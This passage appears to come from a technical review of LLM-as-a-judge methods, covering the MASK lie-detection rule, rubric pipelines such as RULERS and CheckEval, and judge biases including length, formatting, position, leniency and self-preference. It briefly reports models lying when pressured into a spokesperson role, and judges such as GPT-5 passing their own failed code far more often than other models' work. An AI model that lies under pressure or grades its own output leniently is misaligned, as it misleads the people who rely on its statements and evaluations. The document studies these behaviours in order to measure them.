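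Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a rule without weights to detect lying. They put a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by giving it the role of a company spokesperson, and record its statement. In separate conversations, they ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes. An LLM judge works out what the statement and the answers say about the same claim, and code compares the two:

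| | Model believes the claim | Model believes it is false | No consistent belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement affirms the claim | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| Statement denies the claim | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Statement avoids the question | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

The judge never has to decide whether the model was dishonest. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake has not lied under this rule, while a judge that rated honesty directly might mark it down for being wrong. The rule works only if the pressure changes what the model says and not what it believes. If a user's objection convinced a model that 2100 is a leap year, comparing its new answer with its earlier belief would wrongly record a lie.

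## How complete split pipelines compare with direct rating

Most experiments so far changed one step of the judgement at a time. RULERS, a framework by Hong and colleagues, combines all the steps. It agreed with people more closely than direct rating did in all 16 of their comparisons. On essays, however, much of its lead may come from its scoring formula, which uses essay length as well as the judge's verdicts.

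### RULERS from rubric to score

A model first converts the human rubric into a fixed specification with several traits, 20 checklist items, a description of each score level and rules about evidence. For ASAP 2.0, a set of argumentative essays by US pupils that people scored from 1 to 6, the four traits are claim, supporting evidence, organisation and language. A program saves the specification with its hash, and the judge uses the same version for every essay.

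The program then splits the essay into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each checklist item as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. The evidence is a quoted sentence for a claim, a paragraph for the development of an argument, and a short diagnosis with supporting quotations for overall flow. The program checks that the cited text appears where the judge said it does. If no short quotation could settle an item, such as general readability, the judge still marks it but reports lower confidence.

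Code calculates each trait's share of the available points:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2|C_k|}$$

Here d_j is the decision on item j, and C_k is the set of items for trait k. If a trait has five items with decisions of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, its share is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.

The last stage uses 200 texts that people have already scored. A ridge regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, predicts the human score from the trait scores, the length of the text, and indicators such as the judge's confidence. It also uses the squares and products of these inputs. Code then matches the predictions to the distribution of human scores:

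$$\hat{y} = \text{round}\left(F_Y^{-1}(F_Z(z))\right)$$

z is the regression's prediction, F_Z(z) is the share of the 200 texts with a prediction no higher than z, and F_Y⁻¹ finds the human score at the same percentile. Suppose people gave 72% of the texts a 3 or less and 93% a 4 or less. A text at the 80th percentile then gets a 4.

In one example, a pupil urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent people overseas to help after the Second World War. The judge gave a 2 for stating a clear position and a 1 for explaining how the evidence supports it. The trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score of 4 matched the human score.

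### Sixteen comparisons

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two sets of essays (ASAP 2.0 and DREsS, the second written by learners of English), on summaries (SummHF) and on short texts written from structured data (WebNLG). The four judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. The "trait by trait" method scores each trait in a separate call and combines the results.

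| Dataset and judge | Direct | Trait by trait | AutoSCORE | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o-mini | 0.458 | 0.557 | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.708 |
| ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.494 | 0.391 | 0.447 | 0.712 |
| ASAP 2.0, Llama 8B | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.683 |
| ASAP 2.0, Llama 70B | 0.480 | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.380 | 0.718 |
| DREsS, GPT-4o-mini | 0.240 | 0.294 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.529 |
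| DREsS, GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.318 | 0.156 | 0.206 | 0.537 |
| DREsS, Llama 8B | 0.249 | 0.202 | 0.045 | 0.224 | 0.557 |
| DREsS, Llama 70B | 0.297 | 0.371 | 0.171 | 0.114 | 0.537 |
| SummHF, GPT-4o-mini | 0.328 | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.274 | 0.398 |
| SummHF, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.415 |
| SummHF, Llama 8B | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 0.206 |
| SummHF, Llama 70B | 0.426 | 0.163 | 0.042 | 0.461 | 0.445 |
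| WebNLG, GPT-4o-mini | 0.492 | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.562 | 0.614 |
| WebNLG, GPT-4o | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.406 | 0.619 | 0.627 |
| WebNLG, Llama 8B | 0.415 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| WebNLG, Llama 70B | 0.645 | 0.490 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.650 |

RULERS had the highest kappa in 14 of the 16 rows. CheckEval had a higher kappa on SummHF with both Llama judges, and RULERS was barely better than direct rating on WebNLG with Llama 70B.

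Splitting the judgement can't be the whole reason for this lead, because the other three methods also split it and beat direct rating in only 24 of 48 comparisons. Scoring trait by trait won 11 of 16, CheckEval 9 and AutoSCORE 4. Some of the SummHF figures look doubtful, because the two Llama judges have the same kappa to four decimal places both when scoring trait by trait and when using AutoSCORE, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

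### Calibration and essay length

None of the other methods in that table used human scores to adjust their results. Hong and colleagues therefore applied the same regression and distribution matching to those methods' final scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 200 human-scored texts.

| Dataset | Direct | Direct, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
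| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Calibration closed about a third of the gap between direct rating and RULERS on essays and more than half on the other two datasets. With fewer human scores, calibrated direct rating did better than RULERS on the summaries, both with 50 scores (0.362 to 0.281) and with 100 (0.374 to 0.339).

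Hong and colleagues conclude that calibration alone doesn't explain the gains. This holds for the calibration they applied to direct rating, but that calibration used only the judge's final score, so two essays that the judge gives a 3 get the same calibrated score. RULERS can score them differently based on their trait scores and length.

Length matters a great deal on ASAP 2.0. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 open-weight models as direct raters on 1,000 of these essays, and found that human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length. They then fitted several simple formulas to 100 human-scored essays:

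| Input to the formula | Weighted kappa on the other essays |
|---|---|
| Best model's score | 0.538 |
| Average score of the three best models | 0.621 |
| Essay length only | 0.688 |
| Average score of the three best models, plus length | 0.758 |

A formula that used only an essay's length reached 0.688, while RULERS reached 0.702 with the same number of human scores. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different samples of the dataset. Still, RULERS scored between 0.683 and 0.718 with all four judges, including Llama 8B, whose direct ratings had a kappa of only 0.197. If the results depended mainly on the judge's reading of the essay, a weak judge should have done noticeably worse.

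Adding length to the three models' average raised kappa by 0.137, most of the 0.166 gap between calibrated direct rating and RULERS. Length would also explain why RULERS gained much more on the two essay datasets than on the other two, although more detailed essay rubrics could have the same effect.

In one of Rangel and Davalos's fits, the formula was

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar{m} + 1.39\ln(\text{words})$$

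Here m̄ is the average of the three models' scores. If all three give an essay a 3, the formula produces a 4 if the essay has 610 words and a 3 if it has 300. Using length may reproduce teachers' marks, but it also rewards padding, so Rangel and Davalos advise against it for consequential decisions. They recommend reporting a length-only baseline to show how much agreement the judge adds. Hong and colleagues report neither such a baseline nor a version of RULERS without length.

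### Removing one stage at a time

They did remove other parts of RULERS, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.529 | 0.398 | 0.614 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.677 | 0.506 | 0.341 | 0.548 |
| Without evidence | 0.683 | 0.509 | 0.374 | 0.561 |
| Without distribution matching | 0.657 | 0.491 | 0.340 | 0.504 |

Removing the evidence lowered kappa on ASAP 2.0 by 0.024, which is less than the standard error of the version without evidence (0.041). The drop was similar on DREsS and SummHF and larger on WebNLG (0.052). Because kappa fell on all four datasets, evidence may help a little, but no single dataset shows this clearly.

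The standard error on ASAP 2.0 is also seven times that of the full version. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a difference this large would fit a test on about 150 essays instead of all 7,421. Hong and colleagues don't explain it.

The version without distribution matching still uses the regression, so its 0.657 also depends on human scores and possibly on length. No version adds up the trait scores with a rule written in advance, so the experiment can't show how well an uncalibrated split judge works. The closest evidence is CheckEval without calibration, which was level with direct rating on ASAP 2.0 for both GPT judges.

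### CheckEval

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a split judge with a prespecified rule but no quotations. People divide a quality such as fluency into parts and write a few yes/no questions about them. GPT-4o adds questions on related points and more specific versions of existing ones. For instance, a question about whether all words are spelled correctly leads to one about the spelling of names. GPT-4o then removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different quality, or would get a "yes" for a poor text.

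For news summaries in SummEval, the method produced 23 to 35 yes-or-no questions for each of four qualities. The judge answers several questions in one call, and the score is the share answered "yes". Fitting a weight for each question to human scores raised the rank correlation with human ratings for only two of twelve judges.

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval's ratings from 1 to 5, using twelve judges from 2024 or earlier. The average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval rose from 0.399 to 0.481. It rose for every judge, but the best direct raters gained little:

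| Judge | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |

On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogues, two judges did worse with the checklist, and Mistral-Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47. G-Eval also ran without its probability weighting, so it gave each quality a whole-number score, which probably produced many ties. Lee and colleagues tested averaging three ratings only with Mistral-Large on the dialogues, and it made no difference.

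A checklist can also mislead a judge. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists reduced the small model Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with people. In one example, the task was only to name the programming language of a line of code, but one checklist question was whether the response recognised a particular function as characteristic of C.

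CheckEval's larger advantage was in agreement between judges. On SummEval, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.19 for G-Eval and 0.48 for CheckEval across all twelve judges. Among the three largest open models, it was 0.16 for G-Eval and 0.67 for CheckEval.

These figures compare agreement on scores from 1 to 5 with agreement on yes/no answers. When Lee and colleagues reduced G-Eval's scores to two levels, its kappa among the large models rose to about 0.46, still well below CheckEval's. But on the dialogues, CheckEval's advantage almost disappeared for the GPT models (0.54, compared with 0.52 for G-Eval), and the small models had a low kappa of 0.17 with both methods.

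The gap is wider when measured by Krippendorff's alpha than by kappa, but alpha is hard to trust here. The two coefficients are nearly equal on complete yes/no data, yet for G-Eval's three best judges on SummEval, alpha was 0.07 and kappa was 0.47. Missing scores may have lowered alpha.

Judges can also agree on checklist answers because the questions barely distinguish between summaries. If nearly every summary passes one question and fails another, judges will agree on both even if they cannot tell a good summary from a bad one.

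### Repeated runs

Neither RULERS nor CheckEval reports a test of repeated runs. Both teams set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) show in *Rating Roulette* how inconsistent other judges can be across repeated runs. They ran three open models three times with identical prompts and settings, and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha.

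| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even a choice between two categories can be unstable, as on SummaC, where the judge decides only whether a summary is consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of items.

Taking the majority of three verdicts on SummaC raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a trade-off between consistency and performance, although the losses are about the same size as the normal differences between runs.

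More recent measurements show much steadier judges. In tests by Norman and colleagues, alpha across repeated runs on MT-Bench was 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.934 for GLM-5. Older models did just as well in those tests. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.954, whereas the closely related Llama 3.1 70B reached only 0.265 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests. Differences in settings and prompts therefore probably explain much of the gap.

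*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, across 29 tasks. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

A split judge's score could vary less from run to run than a single direct rating because random changes in 20 checklist decisions partly cancel out, but averaging several direct ratings has the same effect.

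### Reworded rubrics and different judges

Hong and colleagues tested whether RULERS depends on how the rubric is presented. They gave GPT-4o-mini the original rubric, a version with the levels in reverse order, and a paraphrase that, for instance, changed "crystal clear" to "distinct clarity". RULERS' kappa with human scores stayed fairly stable across the three versions, while methods that work more directly from the rubric text tended to shift more. The difference was smaller on WebNLG, whose rubric is short and simple.

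Part of this stability may come from calibration. If a paraphrase makes the judge stricter on every essay, refitting the formula to human scores can undo the change. Hong and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same effect with trait-by-trait scoring, which also adjusts the judge's scores afterward.

Individual scores can change even when kappa stays stable. In the experiment by Li, Dou and colleagues, reversing the order of the levels changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores but hardly affected its agreement with people. Hong and colleagues define instability as disagreement between the predicted scores, but for this test they report only agreement with human scores.

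Locking a different draft of the rubric might also have changed the scores. GPT-4o converted each dataset's rubric three times, always into 20 items, but the evidence requirements varied widely. For SummHF, an average of 11.7 items needed a quoted sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2. In one of the three ASAP 2.0 drafts, GPT-4o also added a criterion that the original rubric didn't support.

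On essays, changing the judge affected RULERS less than it affected direct rating, though the shared length input would contribute to this. On SummHF, RULERS still ranged from 0.206 with Llama 8B to 0.445 with Llama 70B.

### Tests with 2026 judges

No study cited here runs a complete split pipeline with judges from 2026, but several 2026 studies test parts of one or measure how well direct rating now works. On ASAP 2.0, the best of Rangel and Davalos's open models, GLM-5.2, reached a kappa of 0.604 by direct rating without calibration. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, both higher than RULERS with any of its 2024 judges and close to the 0.745 between human raters. But those two models scored only 50 essays, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.588 to 0.853. These results also don't show whether the two models would gain from a split.

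In Zhang's experiment on reference texts, the results depended heavily on what the judge split. The table adds two other datasets to the ASQA results described earlier, with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. It gives accuracy, then average tokens per call.

| What the judge checks | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim in the answer | 97.5% (336) | 77.8% (570) | 97.5% (803) |
| The whole answer, with a rubric | 97.0% (365) | 85.0% (493) | 99.3% (511) |
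| Each claim in the reference | 98.5% (327) | 97.5% (631) | 99.5% (862) |
| Claims in both | 98.0% (431) | 90.0% (852) | 98.3% (1,258) |

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions, and checking them claim by claim worked at least as well as the overall rubric for all four judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 97.5% accurate when checking claim by claim and 94.5% accurate with the overall rubric. In QAMPARI, as in ASQA, the faulty answers leave out half of the expected content, and the overall rubric did better. Checking both sides used the most tokens but was never the most accurate method for Opus.

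The ranking also depends on the labels. When one person labelled 60 answers by hand using a looser standard of completeness, checking the answer's claims ranked above the overall rubric for every judge.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also compares having newer judges assess one criterion per call with having them assess the whole rubric at once. Both methods return a separate verdict for each criterion, so the comparison is about halo effects and cost, not about whether to ask the judge for a single number.

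### What the extra steps cost

The table shows the average number of tokens (prompt plus reply) that each method used per text with GPT-4o-mini in Hong and colleagues' tests.

| Dataset | Direct | Trait by trait | AutoSCORE | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1,421 | 5,774 | 3,720 | 1,255 | 4,812 |
| DREsS | 1,048 | 3,936 | 2,218 | 1,071 | 3,592 |
| SummHF | 1,533 | 3,843 | 2,155 | 1,026 | 3,440 |
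| WebNLG | 486 | 2,104 | 1,348 | 752 | 1,869 |

RULERS used 2.2 to 3.8 times as many tokens as direct rating. CheckEval used about as many as direct rating on essays and fewer on summaries, because the judge answers the questions in groups and replies only "yes" or "no".

On ASAP 2.0, an evaluator could therefore get three direct ratings for the price of one RULERS score. In Rangel and Davalos's study, combining three models' ratings with essay length gave a higher kappa than RULERS, though the study used newer models.

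The choice of model can affect cost far more than the choice of method. Lee and colleagues paid about $22 to grade 1,600 summaries using CheckEval with GPT-4o, and $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini. Rangel and Davalos priced direct rating of 1,000 essays with several open models, and the cost ranged from $0.12 with gpt-oss-20b to $7.20 with Kimi-K2.6. Kimi-K2.6 wrote about three times as many tokens per essay as gpt-oss-20b, but each token cost more than 20 times as much. Gemma-4-31B, their second-best open model, cost $0.29.

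Human grading may be the largest expense. RULERS used 200 human scores for each dataset, while Rangel and Davalos's combination of three models and length reached 0.716 with 25 human scores. Essay scores are spread over most of the scale, so even a small sample is informative. But if only 2% of transcripts are deceptive, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of them, too few to fit a formula for recognising deception.

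## Which biases remain after the split

Human graders of the ASAP 2.0 essays tended to prefer longer ones, and RULERS may have learned that preference when it fitted its formula to their scores. A split judge can also pass on the model's own biases, because the model still chooses the quotations and categories. Researchers have measured how much splitting reduces some of these biases, but not others.

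| Bias towards | What might reduce it | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Extraction, because padding gives the judge nothing to quote | Yes, for padding, with small models |
| Style and formatting | Removing the formatting before extraction | None |
| Position | Grading one response at a time | Follows from the design, and direct rating shares it |
| The judge's own model family | Narrow criteria and a total computed by code | Tested, with no gain over direct rating |
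| Labels in the prompt | Locking the evidence before the verdict | Yes, with small models |
| High or low scores overall | Calibration | Yes, but much of the error remains |
| Similar scores on all criteria | A separate call for each criterion | Yes, in one exploratory test |

### Length

A long answer can look thorough even when the extra text adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) tested five judges for this and other biases. The judges compared pairs of answers using nine strategies, from a plain prompt to combinations of rubrics, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers.

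In the length test, a model expanded 50 answers without adding new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0. The style score works the same way, with formatted text in place of longer text.

| Judge | Style, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, with reasoning | Length, with reasoning, rubric and swap |
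|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A length correction that suits Llama would therefore make Claude's scores less accurate. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

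In the strategy in the last column, the judge scores five criteria and explains its reasoning. This partly resembles a split judge, although the model still picks the winner. Under this strategy, four of the five judges shifted towards favouring longer answers. A single verdict can change the score by up to 0.04, so small changes mean little, but GPT-4o's score changed by 0.32. Completeness was one of the five criteria, which may have led the judges to favour extra text.

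Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. A July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues added stock padding to answers and found less bias in stronger judges. Measured verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for four MiniMax models, M2 to M2.7. The stronger judges were also less sensitive to how finely the scale was divided.

In Tapwal and colleagues' experiment, locking the evidence made judges much less sensitive to padding. Extraction probably protects less against extra on-topic text, because a longer reply has more chances to meet each item on a checklist. Unless the rule includes penalties, adding a sentence cannot lower the score.

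### Style and formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The study gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which marks headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik tested both orders, so position does not explain the effect.

Formatting can make an answer easier to use, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and four other judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Two people are a small sample, but they agreed on only about half of the pairs, which suggests that human readers have little consistent preference between the versions.

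The preference also depends on the subject. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both had a style bias of 1.00, the highest possible, on mathematics, but only 0.25 and 0 respectively on creative writing. Formatting is therefore more likely to distort a comparison of two models on technical questions than on creative writing.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Adding the rubric and the swap raised it again, to 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. Soumik recommends normalising the formatting before judging. A program could do this before a split judge extracts evidence, but the study did not test this.

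If replies keep their formatting, extraction could hide a bias toward formatted replies. A judge can easily find a warning under the heading "Risks" but may miss the same warning in the middle of a long paragraph. The formatted reply then earns the point with a genuine quotation, so the program that checks quotations doesn't detect the bias.

### Position

When both answers were identical, Soumik's judges had a position bias of at most 0.04. Yang and colleagues found much more instability on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

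A test can find no average position bias even when the order of the answers affects individual verdicts. If swapping the answers moves six verdicts towards the first answer and six towards the second, the average bias is zero, but 12 verdicts depended on the order. A test that uses identical answers can also miss the bias because judges can call them a tie, which is harder to justify when the answers differ.

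In Soumik's study, judging each pair in both orders and recording conflicting verdicts as ties raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties. The same method lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

Combining the swap with reasoning and a rubric gave the highest agreement on MT-Bench, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (kappa 0.549), up from 63.5% with the plain prompt. On LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

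A judge that grades one response at a time, whether by direct rating or in split steps, can't be affected by the order in which two responses are presented. The order of the levels in the rubric can still affect both kinds of judge.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer questions and grade one another's answers. Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. The researchers could therefore count how often a judge passed an answer that had failed:

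$$R_J = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G \in S_J} O(J,G)}$$

O(J,G) is the share of model G's failed criteria that judge J marks as met, and S_J is the set of models from families other than J's. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge marks its own failed criteria as met twice as often as those of unrelated models.

On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two ratios differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got 97% of its code verdicts right, so its high ratio means that its few false passes were concentrated in its own answers. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by grading difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three groups that included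 its failures.

On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of five models did, after correction for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher, while the two Llama models showed no strong self-preference.

The study also compared four grading formats, using nine open-weight judges and the criteria a program can check. Judges graded one criterion per call, graded all criteria in one call, stated the fraction of criteria met, or chose the better of two answers. Self-preference was by far the strongest when judges chose between answers. It was about the same when judges stated the fraction as when they graded each criterion and code added up the verdicts. Narrow criteria and a computed total therefore did not reduce this bias compared with a direct rating based on the same criteria.

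Grading one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than grading all the criteria together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to excuse failures in its own output. None of these prompts required quotations, so the comparison did not test evidence extraction.

Extraction might not reduce self-preference if the judge finds evidence more readily in text that resembles its own. Suppose a reply to the café owner says, "The numbers will need some attention." A judge that tends to phrase warnings this way may quote the sentence as a warning, while another judge finds no warning. The study indirectly supports this, because self-preference depended on recognition. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. An evaluator could have a model from another family extract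 the evidence, although this is untested.

A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models tested.

### Labels in the prompt

A judge may also see a label that sways it, such as the name of the model or an earlier verdict. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied judges that check whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. For example, one entry might be the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other the whole film series. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 received both entries and a system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported that decision.

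The researchers then reversed the displayed decision and left the evidence unchanged. Even with a prompt that required eight steps of reasoning from the evidence, scores moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest judge, was the most sensitive to the displayed decision.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal caution that this shows the scores depend on the label, which does not by itself establish bias. The judges were grading the decision, so their scores should change when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one.

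A second test measured how often the judges scored a correct decision higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, and in many cases the judges did worse than guessing. When the models saw no decision and predicted the match themselves, the figure for telling matches from non-matches was 0.93 or more on several datasets. Predicting a match is a different task from judging a decision, so the improvement may not come only from hiding the decision.

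To apply this result, a split judge can decide whether the entries match without seeing the system's answer. Code then compares the judge's decision with that answer, much as MASK compares a model's statement with its belief. An evaluator can also leave out labels that are irrelevant to the grade. If the labels must stay, locking the evidence helps, as Tapwal and colleagues found.

### Leniency and severity

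In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the models' written judgments. GPT-4o received the correct legal analysis and scored eight criteria in one prompt.

| Written by | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o |
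|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The graded models had cited irrelevant legal provisions and some that did not exist. Dividing the grade into criteria did not help GPT-4o detect these errors. Checking that its quotations appear in the graded answer would not have helped either, because an invented article does appear in the answer that cites it. The program would have to look up each cited article in the law.

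GPT-4o's totals were 63 points too high on average. Subtracting 63 from each gives 25, 27 and 22, which corrects the average but still ranks Claude's answer first and hides how poor Bielik's was. These results show what can go wrong, but three answers and one older judge are too few to estimate how often it does.

Other judges are too strict. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on five skills, for up to 1,000 points in total. Eleven of the models scored lower than the human reference on average. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it, yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points.

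Describing the levels does not remove the bias toward low scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose described levels for each criterion. On six of seven datasets, all three gave lower levels on average than people did, whether they graded one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two of five levels, while no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. The researchers had rounded nearly half of those human labels up from halfway between two levels, which exaggerates the gap. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written descriptions left out.

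Sunkavalli measured how much calibration reduces the judges' errors. Without calibration, the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 10 human-scored essays, reduced it to 167. With 100 essays, it fell to 160. A fitted line reduced it to 154.

Calibration can also replace one kind of mistake with another. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict judge, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

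### Spillover from one criterion to another

Karp and colleagues describe the exam answers as fluent and, at first glance, convincing, so a halo effect may have raised GPT-4o's marks for legal reasoning. The model also generates its scores in sequence, so a high early mark may influence later ones.

Separate calls keep the earlier scores out of the prompt. This can weaken the halo effect but not eliminate it, because the judge still reads the whole response in each call.

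Sunkavalli used six inexpensive models to compare scoring all five criteria in one call with scoring each in a separate call. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If the remaining errors on different criteria rise and fall together, the judge is probably carrying an impression from one criterion to another. The median correlation between those errors was 0.31 with a single call and 0.16 with separate calls, and it fell for five of the six models. The test was exploratory, and the judges gave scores without quoting evidence.

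Human graders have the same problem. On one set of American school essays, the LLM judges had a median correlation of 0.19, and the two human raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the LLM judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading the whole rubric at once. They may also slightly increase self-preference, as they did in the study by Pombal and colleagues. A split judge could also classify each criterion from only the quotations extracted for it, without seeing the rest of the response, but none of these studies tested that.

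### Why a vote does not remove a shared bias

Majority votes correct a mistake only if most of the judges don't share it. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each item its own probability q that a vote is correct:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent across votes, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. If the correlation between the votes' errors is 0.7, the majority is right only 71% of the time.

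On LLMBar, the correlation between repeated votes was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

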